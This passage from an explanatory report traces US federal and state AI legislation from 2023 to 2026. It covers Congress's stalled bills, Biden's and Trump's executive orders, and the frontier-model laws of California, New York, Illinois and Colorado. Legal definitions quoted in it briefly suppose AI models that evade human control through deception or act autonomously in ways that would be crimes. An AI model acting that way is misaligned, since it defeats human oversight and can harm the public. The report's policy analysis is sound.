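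Cantwell's Commerce Committee was to take up many of the bills, but it was already behind schedule. It pulled the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act from a markup in May 2024, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), and then postponed the markup several times. Axios (2024) attributed the delays to policy and scheduling conflicts, and reported that Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments.

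On July 31 the committee finally approved ten AI bills, the CREATE AI Act by a 19–7 vote and the others by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Most of the bills dealt with research, education or voluntary standards. The VET AI Act, for example, concerned outside audits of AI systems, and the TEST AI Act concerned government testing. The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act came closer to a broad law. As introduced, it would have required companies that deploy AI for high-impact decisions to report to the Commerce Department.

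The Future of AI Innovation Act, sponsored by Cantwell and Young, drew the most attention of any bill. It would have given a permanent legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, and directed it to write voluntary guidelines and help build facilities for testing models. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed it. Among significant AI bills, it was a strong candidate to pass in 2024 because it had sponsors from both parties and industry support, and imposed no duties on companies.

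Cruz opposed the bill because he saw it as an extension of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In remarks quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, he said it would put "a radical AI Safety Institute" into law, and he objected to NIST treating misinformation and bias as risks of AI. Communications Daily (2024) reported that his attempt to rescind Biden's order failed 14–12 on party lines. Axios (2024) reported that no other senator backed his proposal to replace the bill with a ten-year bar on Biden's order and similar federal policies. These were probably separate amendments, because the party-line vote means the committee's other Republicans supported rescinding the order.

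The committee adopted several other Cruz amendments. Among other things, one would have prohibited federal agencies from issuing rules or guidance that AI systems should be designed "in an equitable way." Democrats would probably have wanted that language removed before a final vote, so the bill left committee with a new dispute.

Young later said nobody had ever offered a "substantive objection" to the bill. He had a point about its details, since Cruz mostly objected to whose policy the bill would make permanent. But with little floor time left, the sponsors depended on unanimous consent, which Cruz could block regardless of the merits of his argument.

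The fate of other AI bills that July depended heavily on senators' consent. The Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. But on July 31, opponents blocked two bipartisan bills on AI deepfakes in political advertising that Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar had brought to the floor, as Schumer recounted the next day in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*. The previous October, Schumer had called elections his top priority.

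### The House changes speakers and waits for a report

Any Senate bill also had to pass the House. In the summer of 2023, Speaker McCarthy was willing to talk with Schumer about AI. McCarthy opposed a new AI regulator, but Schumer said McCarthy liked the idea of the forums and thought the House should do something on AI, Grisales reported for NPR in *Sen. Schumer hopes legislation regulating AI can pass a divided Congress*. On October 3, eight Republicans joined the Democrats to remove McCarthy, and the House had no elected speaker for three weeks. Schumer then had to start again with the new speaker, Mike Johnson.

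Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a bipartisan task force on February 20, 2024, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024) described the task force's assignment as a comprehensive report on possible legislation and "guardrails." Schumer's group was about to finish much the same assignment in the Senate.

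In June, at a meeting led by House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, Republican members opposed both Biden's order and the Senate roadmap, according to a person in the room who spoke to Axios (2024). The person said House Republicans would reject bills that created agencies, required licenses, spent money on research or exposed developers to suits by trial lawyers. Those conditions ruled out the core of the Blumenthal-Hawley plan and the roadmap's $32 billion, and arguably the AI Safety Institute, depending on whether it counted as an agency.

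Young answered that he and Scalise agreed on "no new bureaucratic agency, no heavy-handed licensing regime," and that every bill with a chance in the Senate that year fit this view. Young was the Republican Schumer relied on most, and he had ruled out the kind of law that Altman had called for a year earlier. By the summer of 2024, only modest bills on research and standards had a realistic chance of passing Congress.

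Some House Republicans did want such bills. On September 11 the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills, including the CREATE AI Act and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, its version of the AI Safety Institute bill. However, congressional staff told FedScoop that the House and Senate versions were fairly different, so the chambers would have to negotiate before either could become law.

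The task force published its report on December 17, when the Congress had two and a half weeks left, too little time to pass bills based on it. The report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations, and generally advised Congress to proceed in steps and rely on existing agencies to regulate AI in their own sectors. In a statement released by Hakeem Jeffries's office (2024), Obernolte called it a roadmap for Congress. Like the Senate's roadmap, it could only guide later bills.

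### How the bills fell out of the year-end deals

Backers of the committee bills had always planned to attach them to must-pass legislation in December. The November election, in which Republicans won the presidency and both chambers, made this much harder. Axios (2024) noted a week later that Republicans had little reason to make deals with Democrats when they could wait for full control. Cruz in particular had reason to wait because he was about to chair the Commerce Committee.

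The sponsors kept trying to get the AI Safety Institute into the defense bill. In NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, Obernolte said he was "highly confident" that at least part of the proposal would advance, and Lieu saw "a reasonable shot." Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a letter of support in October. Bill Foster, a Democrat on the task force, was doubtful because Republicans avoided anything that might spend money or look like regulation. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) that Republicans might postpone the matter because they thought the institute's remit was too broad.

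Foster and Castro were right. On December 10, Schumer told the Senate that he and Johnson had agreed that the committees should keep working toward AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. In the speech, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), he blamed a "handful" of them and thanked Young and Rounds. Schumer had an interest in blaming the other party, but Axios also reported that a few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, had kept the bills out of must-pass legislation. Schumer did not mention the House Republicans' objections in June, which suggest that Johnson's members might not have accepted a deal either.

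According to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024), the AI provisions in the defense bill passed on December 18 directed defense agencies to start pilot programs and other projects to adopt AI, but did not substantially regulate its use.

Congress's last opportunity was the year-end spending bill. Axios (2024) reported that the text released on December 17 included the TAKE IT DOWN Act but none of the other bills to regulate AI. Trump then objected to the deal, and Congress replaced it with the stripped-down version described earlier, which dropped the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

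### The count, and where each bill stopped

The *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, lists more than 150 AI bills in the 118th Congress, none of which became law. It covers bills that would restrict high-risk AI, require evaluations or labels, name a regulator, create liability, set rules for data, or order studies that could inform regulation. It excludes bills that only fund research or train workers, and evidently also excludes AI clauses in the defense bill.

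The failure of all 150 AI bills is, on its own, poor evidence that Congress was unusually resistant to AI legislation. At the 1.7% success rate for all bills in that Congress, 150 bills would produce two or three laws on average, and the chance of getting none would be about 8% if each bill's fate were independent. The true chance was higher, because many of the bills that do pass are trivial.

The places where the bills stopped are more informative. None of the main ones lost a recorded vote on the floor of either chamber.

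| Measure | Where it stopped |
|---|---|
| Schumer's comprehensive legislation | Before introduction; the working group never published bill text |
| Blumenthal-Hawley licensing framework | Before introduction; still an outline in June 2024 |
| $32 billion a year for AI | Appropriations; Congress never provided the increase |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act; VET AI Act; TEST AI Act | After approval by Senate Commerce, with no floor vote |
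| Future of AI Innovation Act and its House counterpart | After committee approval in each chamber; negotiators left both out of the year-end bills |
| CREATE AI Act | After committee approval in both chambers, with no floor vote in either |
| Klobuchar's two election deepfake bills | On the Senate floor, where opponents blocked them |
| DEFIANCE Act | In the House, after unanimous Senate passage |
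| TAKE IT DOWN Act | In the December spending talks, after Senate passage |

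## Biden's 2023 executive order and its repeal

On October 30, 2023, while Schumer's forums were still under way, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. He based this requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Neither the House nor the Senate passed a comparable requirement in 2023 or 2024, and Biden's requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

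### The duty to report, and the law behind it

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let the president direct industry toward military needs. The act also lets the government demand information from companies. Biden used it to give the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to.

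The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples include models that would help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Companies had to report:

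- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the finished model's parameters, and how the holder secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and any steps the company took in response.

The requirement to report test results was weaker than it sounds. The tests were supposed to follow guidance from NIST, but until NIST wrote it, companies had to report results only from relevant tests they had chosen to run, such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

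Officials cannot easily tell in advance which models will be dangerous, so Biden set interim thresholds based on computing power. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report their location and total power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, a speed at which training a model at the general threshold would take about twelve days.

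Biden used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for cloud computing. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their servers.

A company that filed the required reports could still train and release any model. The order created no license, minimum safety standard or power to stop a release, all of which would probably have needed a statute. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, published seven weeks earlier, would have gone much further.

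### What agencies had to do, and what they had done by January 2025

Most of the order assigned work to the government itself. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in Georgetown University's AGORA database of AI policies, classifies it as applying primarily to government, not the private sector. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines on safe development and testing. The Energy Department had the same deadline to plan tools for checking whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as power grids, had 90 days to assess how AI might affect it.

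Some of this could eventually have bound companies, because Biden told agencies to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory for infrastructure operators, but he could only encourage independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to join in. He also called on Congress to pass a data privacy law.

Agencies finished much of the paperwork. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies operate, published draft rules for the government's own use of AI two days after the order. *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* (Turner Lee and Malamud, 2024) described the draft as requiring agencies to publish AI strategies, assess the impact of their systems and appoint chief AI officers. The final version followed on March 28, 2024, and NIST published its guidance on generative AI that July. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute to do the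 testing, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their new models before and after release.

The department made less progress on the parts that bound companies. It proposed the cloud rule in January 2024, began collecting information from developers early that year, and in September proposed a regulation to require regular reports. It had finalized neither rule when Biden left office, so a new administration could easily end the reporting scheme by stopping work on the proposal.

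### The repeal and what survived it

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Trump did so on January 20, 2025, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's directives. According to the legal database CounselStack, the repeal is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148.

Three days later, Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence." It imposed no duties on AI companies. Trump told his advisers to write an action plan and to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI.

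The main part of Biden's policy to end was mandatory reporting by AI developers. More of the rest survived the review than might be expected from the repeal. In April 2025 the budget office replaced Biden's rules for agencies with its own, but kept the chief AI officers and required extra safeguards for high-impact uses. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its focus to national security and voluntary standards. CAISI kept working with developers on testing.

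### Trump's return to model testing in 2026

For more than a year after the repeal, the White House showed little interest in new safeguards for frontier models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that Anthropic's announcement alarmed officials and prompted the White House to reverse course. On May 5, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the government test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreement a sharp change of approach.

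Trump then prepared his own order but postponed signing it in May, saying that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it might have hindered America's lead over China (The Washington Times, 2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the earlier draft would have asked for 90 days of access to models before release, and that the White House dropped it after the industry complained. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, cut the period to 30 days.

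| | Biden's order (October 2023) | Trump's order (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a published computing threshold, until the Commerce Department set other conditions | Those the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates, using classified tests of cyber capability |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
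| Obligation on companies | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Trump's order was more ambitious than Biden's in one respect, because officials learn more from using a model than from reading its developer's test results. The 30 days also come before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners," such as infrastructure operators, and so possibly well before the public release. But a developer can refuse, and according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The law firm King & Spalding quoted a White House post denying that the government was overseeing models at all, since such "overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

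Safety advocates still welcomed the order. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told NOTUS that it was "an immense shift" from the previous year, when the White House had rejected AI safety as a concern. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) drew a similar conclusion from the order and a national security memorandum that followed on June 6. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that some of the new tasks resembled those in the order Trump had repealed.

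It is hard to judge how well the testing works. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not tell Axios what was in it, and Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the text. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the government has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposed bringing in federally funded research centers as outside assessors.

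On September 29 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on safety. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), the companies would monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire outside auditors, and have a board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty.

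The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The only binding step that day was an order for federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence."

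### Did the order make a statute less likely?

The timing of events does not fit well with the theory that Biden's order relieved pressure on Congress by letting members tell voters that the government was already dealing with AI. If the theory were right, legislative work should have slowed after Biden signed the order in October 2023 and picked up after the repeal. But Schumer's schedule was already slipping before the order. Afterward the working group held seven more forums, and in July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills. Congress also passed no broad AI law in the nearly two years after the repeal, though this is weak evidence because Republicans took control of the Senate and the White House in the same month as the repeal.

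The leading supporters of legislation still considered it necessary after the order. Schumer said around the time of the signing that an executive order could do only so much and that the real answer was legislation. Turner Lee and Malamud argued in January 2024 that, without Congress, the order's guidelines might prove "toothless and transitory." They understated its force, since its reporting requirement did bind companies, but they were right that the next president could reverse it.

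Republican critics also thought the decision belonged to Congress. In March 2024 the House Oversight Committee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI," where Republicans attacked the use of the Defense Production Act. Just Security's *House Meeting on White House AI Overreach Highlights Congressional Inaction* reported that, despite the partisan argument, participants agreed that Congress had failed to regulate the technology. Democrat Gerry Connolly replied that when one branch of government fails to act, others have to fill the vacuum. By his account, congressional inaction caused the order, which is the reverse of the relief theory.

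Trump's 2026 order is another, limited test. In the same week, according to Pillsbury, a bipartisan group released a discussion draft of a federal AI framework. They must have started writing it before Trump signed the order, so its release is weak evidence of the order's effect, but a White House plan for testing models evidently did not persuade them to withhold it. The September accord may have a different effect, because companies can now cite promises they made alongside the president. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

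There is better evidence that Biden's order hurt legislation by making AI safety a partisan subject. Republicans campaigned against the order in 2024, and Cruz used it to argue against the bill on the AI Safety Institute. The order may have been decisive for that bill. The Trump administration kept the institute under another name and later had it test models from the largest developers, so Republican opposition in 2024 was probably due more to the institute's association with Biden, and to its work on bias and misinformation, than to government testing itself. The order was probably not decisive for broader bills, since the House Republicans who met with Scalise in June 2024 also rejected new agencies and licenses.

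## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

While Biden's order was in force, State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, tried to write a stricter version of it into California law. He introduced Senate Bill 1047 on February 7, 2024, and both chambers of the legislature had passed it by August 29. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill came closer than any other of the period to putting binding safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

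### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden had set, and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that adapted a covered model through further training, known as fine-tuning, became responsible for the new version only if it spent more than $10 million on it. The cost tests exempted nearly all startups and university labs.

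The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm." This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also meant harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer's duties came in stages:

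- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut down promptly the training run and every copy of the model under its control.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of doing so.
- Each year from 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor to check its compliance, and a senior executive had to sign a statement about the remaining risks.
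- It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the state attorney general.

Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the computing thresholds.

The bill gave members of the public no right to sue. The attorney general could seek a penalty when a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages and order a company to stop the violation.

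SB 1047's strongest provision was its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and Biden's executive order had no equivalent. The bill did not go as far as the licensing that Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, because developers did not need an official's approval before releasing a model.

### The opponents who wanted Congress to decide

The Assembly passed the final bill 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law what large AI companies had already promised to do. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk after some hesitation.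 Other prominent researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, thought it would hurt open-source AI and academic research.

Meta and Google opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August Wiener dropped a planned regulatory division and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it.

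OpenAI's main objection to the bill was that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. In a letter to Wiener that August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that these models were important for national security and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked Congress for stricter rules than those in the bill.

Several members of Congress also opposed SB 1047, which was unusual for a state bill. Eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto it, and former speaker Nancy Pelosi criticized it publicly. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which approved nine AI bills on September 11, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, but none of the nine became law.

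The arguments for federal rules were reasonable. Federal officials hold the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model helps someone build a weapon, and companies sell the same model in every state. But these arguments justified vetoing a state bill only if Congress was likely to act. By then House Republicans had ruled out new agencies and licenses, and Cruz was holding up a bill that imposed no duties on companies.

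### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom disagreed with those who said California had no role in the national security side of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress."

Newsom's stated objection was that the bill covered models based on their size. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law covering only the most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill did not account for how people used a system, and would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He said he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

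Newsom's stated reasons do not fully explain the veto. A year later, he signed a bill that was at least as open to his complaint about size, since it used the same computing threshold and applied its main duties only to companies with large revenues. That bill differed mostly in requiring much less of companies, which suggests that the strength of SB 1047's duties mattered more to him than he said. Industry opposition may also have influenced him. The Los Angeles Times mentioned this opposition in its headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the Chamber of Commerce had urged a veto.

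Wiener responded that developers now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, given "Congress's continuing paralysis" over technology (quoted in The Verge Today's *California AI safety bill 1047 vetoed Gavin Newsom*). Less than three months later, Congress left even the AI Safety Institute bill out of its year-end deals.

### What survived in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on how the state should approach frontier models. The group's leaders included Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener based Senate Bill 53 on the report, which was published in June 2025, and two of the three organizations that had sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53. The state Senate gave final approval by 29–8 on September 13 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

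The new law relies mainly on disclosure. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses only internally, which SB 1047 would not have required in that form. The law protects employees who assess critical risks if they report a danger. But the company decides how much risk is acceptable, and the state can penalize it only if it breaks its plan, even if the plan is weak.

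New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025. The version the legislature passed in June was closer to SB 1047. Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* quotes an Axios report that industry lobbyists, arguing that state laws should be uniform, negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to SB 53, while its sponsors won stricter rules on reporting incidents. Hochul signed the amended text on March 27, 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), the amendments reduced the number of developers covered, cut the penalties and delayed enforcement to 2027.

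| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (New York, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, on much the same definitions as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
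| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped | Dropped in the rewrite |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Dropped | Not required |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

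SB 1047's penalties would have grown with the size of the model. For one that took $1 billion of computing power to train, a first violation that caused harm could have brought a penalty of $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly. It counts the theft of a model only if the theft leads to death or injury, whereas SB 1047 would have counted a theft that clearly raised the risk of critical harm.

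In the summer of 2025, SB 53 still required audits but delayed them until 2030 to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed the requirement from the final text.

New York rewrote the RAISE Act so extensively that forecasters argued over whether it had passed. Manifold's question on the act was to resolve as "has become law" unless amendments had produced a fundamentally different bill. The trader who wrote the question at first doubted that much of the original remained, then used two AI models to compare the texts. Both classified the final version as the same bill, and the question resolved on that basis. A similar problem would arise with any forecast about a named federal bill.

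### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, with one major addition, a requirement that companies hire independent auditors. The auditors will check whether each company has kept to its own safety framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). SB 1047's audits would have covered more, because they would have tested compliance with duties set by the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

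The Illinois bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, so a frontier safety law with an audit requirement need not be partisan. Other states have moved more cautiously. Connecticut enacted only whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers. In September 2026 California created a voluntary system of independent safety assessments. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, explained that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do the job (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

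### What became of the argument for waiting

Opponents of state AI laws still say that Congress should decide, but fewer of them now argue that states should therefore do nothing. Anthropic preferred federal rules but endorsed SB 53 because AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington," as quoted in *U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills*. According to The Hill's *Newsom signs new AI rules*, prominent California Democrats in Congress had criticized SB 1047, but SB 53 had a warmer reception.

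In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom wrote that if Washington adopted national standards at least as protective as California's, the two sets of rules would need to be aligned, and he encouraged the legislature to do so. SB 53 lets companies meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has judged equivalent or stricter, but Congress has not written one. Newsom was still asking for "robust, national regulations" in September 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*.

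State laws on frontier models have so far diverged less than those who feared a patchwork expected. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The unfinished state AI regulation debate* compares AI with data privacy, where many states copied California's 2018 law and left companies with a complicated set of similar but different rules. It also warned that California could set the standard for everyone, and this second prediction has held up better. The three frontier laws share a template, partly because lobbyists asked for one, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

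In Washington, the same argument has mostly become a case for overriding state laws. Republicans tried to do so in 2025 and 2026, at first without proposing federal duties to replace those laws. California's SB 53 also overrides local governments, canceling any city or county rule on catastrophic risk from frontier developers adopted since the start of 2025.

### Colorado's broad law never took effect

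SB 53 and similar laws bind a handful of companies, but Colorado tried something much closer to a broad AI law. Its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made or substantially influenced important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, education and health care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The businesses also had to run risk-management programs and assess their systems' effects.

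Polis, a Democrat, signed the act with "reservations," according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In 2025, legislators failed to agree on amendments and instead delayed the starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. According to the company blog Enterprise DNA, a magistrate judge halted enforcement on April 27, 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case against the law.

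On May 14, 2026, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the act before any of it had taken effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* compare the two versions:

- Legislators removed the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programs.
- Companies must still disclose their use of automated tools that materially influence important decisions, and keep records.
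- The attorney general alone enforces the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.
- A developer's liability now extends only to uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

The new law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cautioned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

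Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the rewrite to scrutiny from both the federal government and Polis. Polis and the state's own businesses seem to have been the earlier cause, because his reservations and the first attempts to amend the act came before Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws and the Justice Department became involved. Federal pressure probably added urgency in 2026.

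Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act began as a sweeping proposal, but legislators removed most of the duties on private companies before passing it in 2025 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). The final law mainly bans specific abuses, such as using AI to produce child sexual abuse material. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes a "near total collapse" that year of broad laws against discrimination by algorithms. State legislatures, like Congress, have found it hard to impose duties on every industry that uses AI. They have had more success with rules for a few large developers or for a single harm.

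### Republican-led states under White House pressure

In 2026 several Republican legislators found that the White House opposed even modest state bills. Trump's December 2025 order had told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered excessive. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) described the effects in March.

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis backed proposals that included restrictions on AI systems using people's names and likenesses without consent. They stalled in the state House, where Speaker Danny Perez said he preferred that federal regulators lead. A bill requiring parents' consent before minors could use certain chatbots sat in committee for almost two months. Utah did not pass a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have made AI companies publish safety and child-protection plans.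 Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he supported a federal standard but that "silencing states is not the answer."

Bloomberg Government wrote that Utah's session ended without passing any of the several AI bills under debate, which is too broad if it means all AI bills. Utah passed narrower measures that year, including one that stops health insurers from using AI to deny care without a doctor's input, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*.

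Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, found the same pattern nationally. In 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 1, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. But the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109, and states under full Republican control were nearly as likely to have passed one (61%) as states under full Democratic control (69%). Eight Republican-controlled states enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products. Trump's order had exempted child safety laws, which made these bills safer for Republicans to support. Federal pressure seems to have affected what states regulated more than whether they legislated, although Brennen could not separate its influence from ordinary yearly variation.

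### How many laws the states passed

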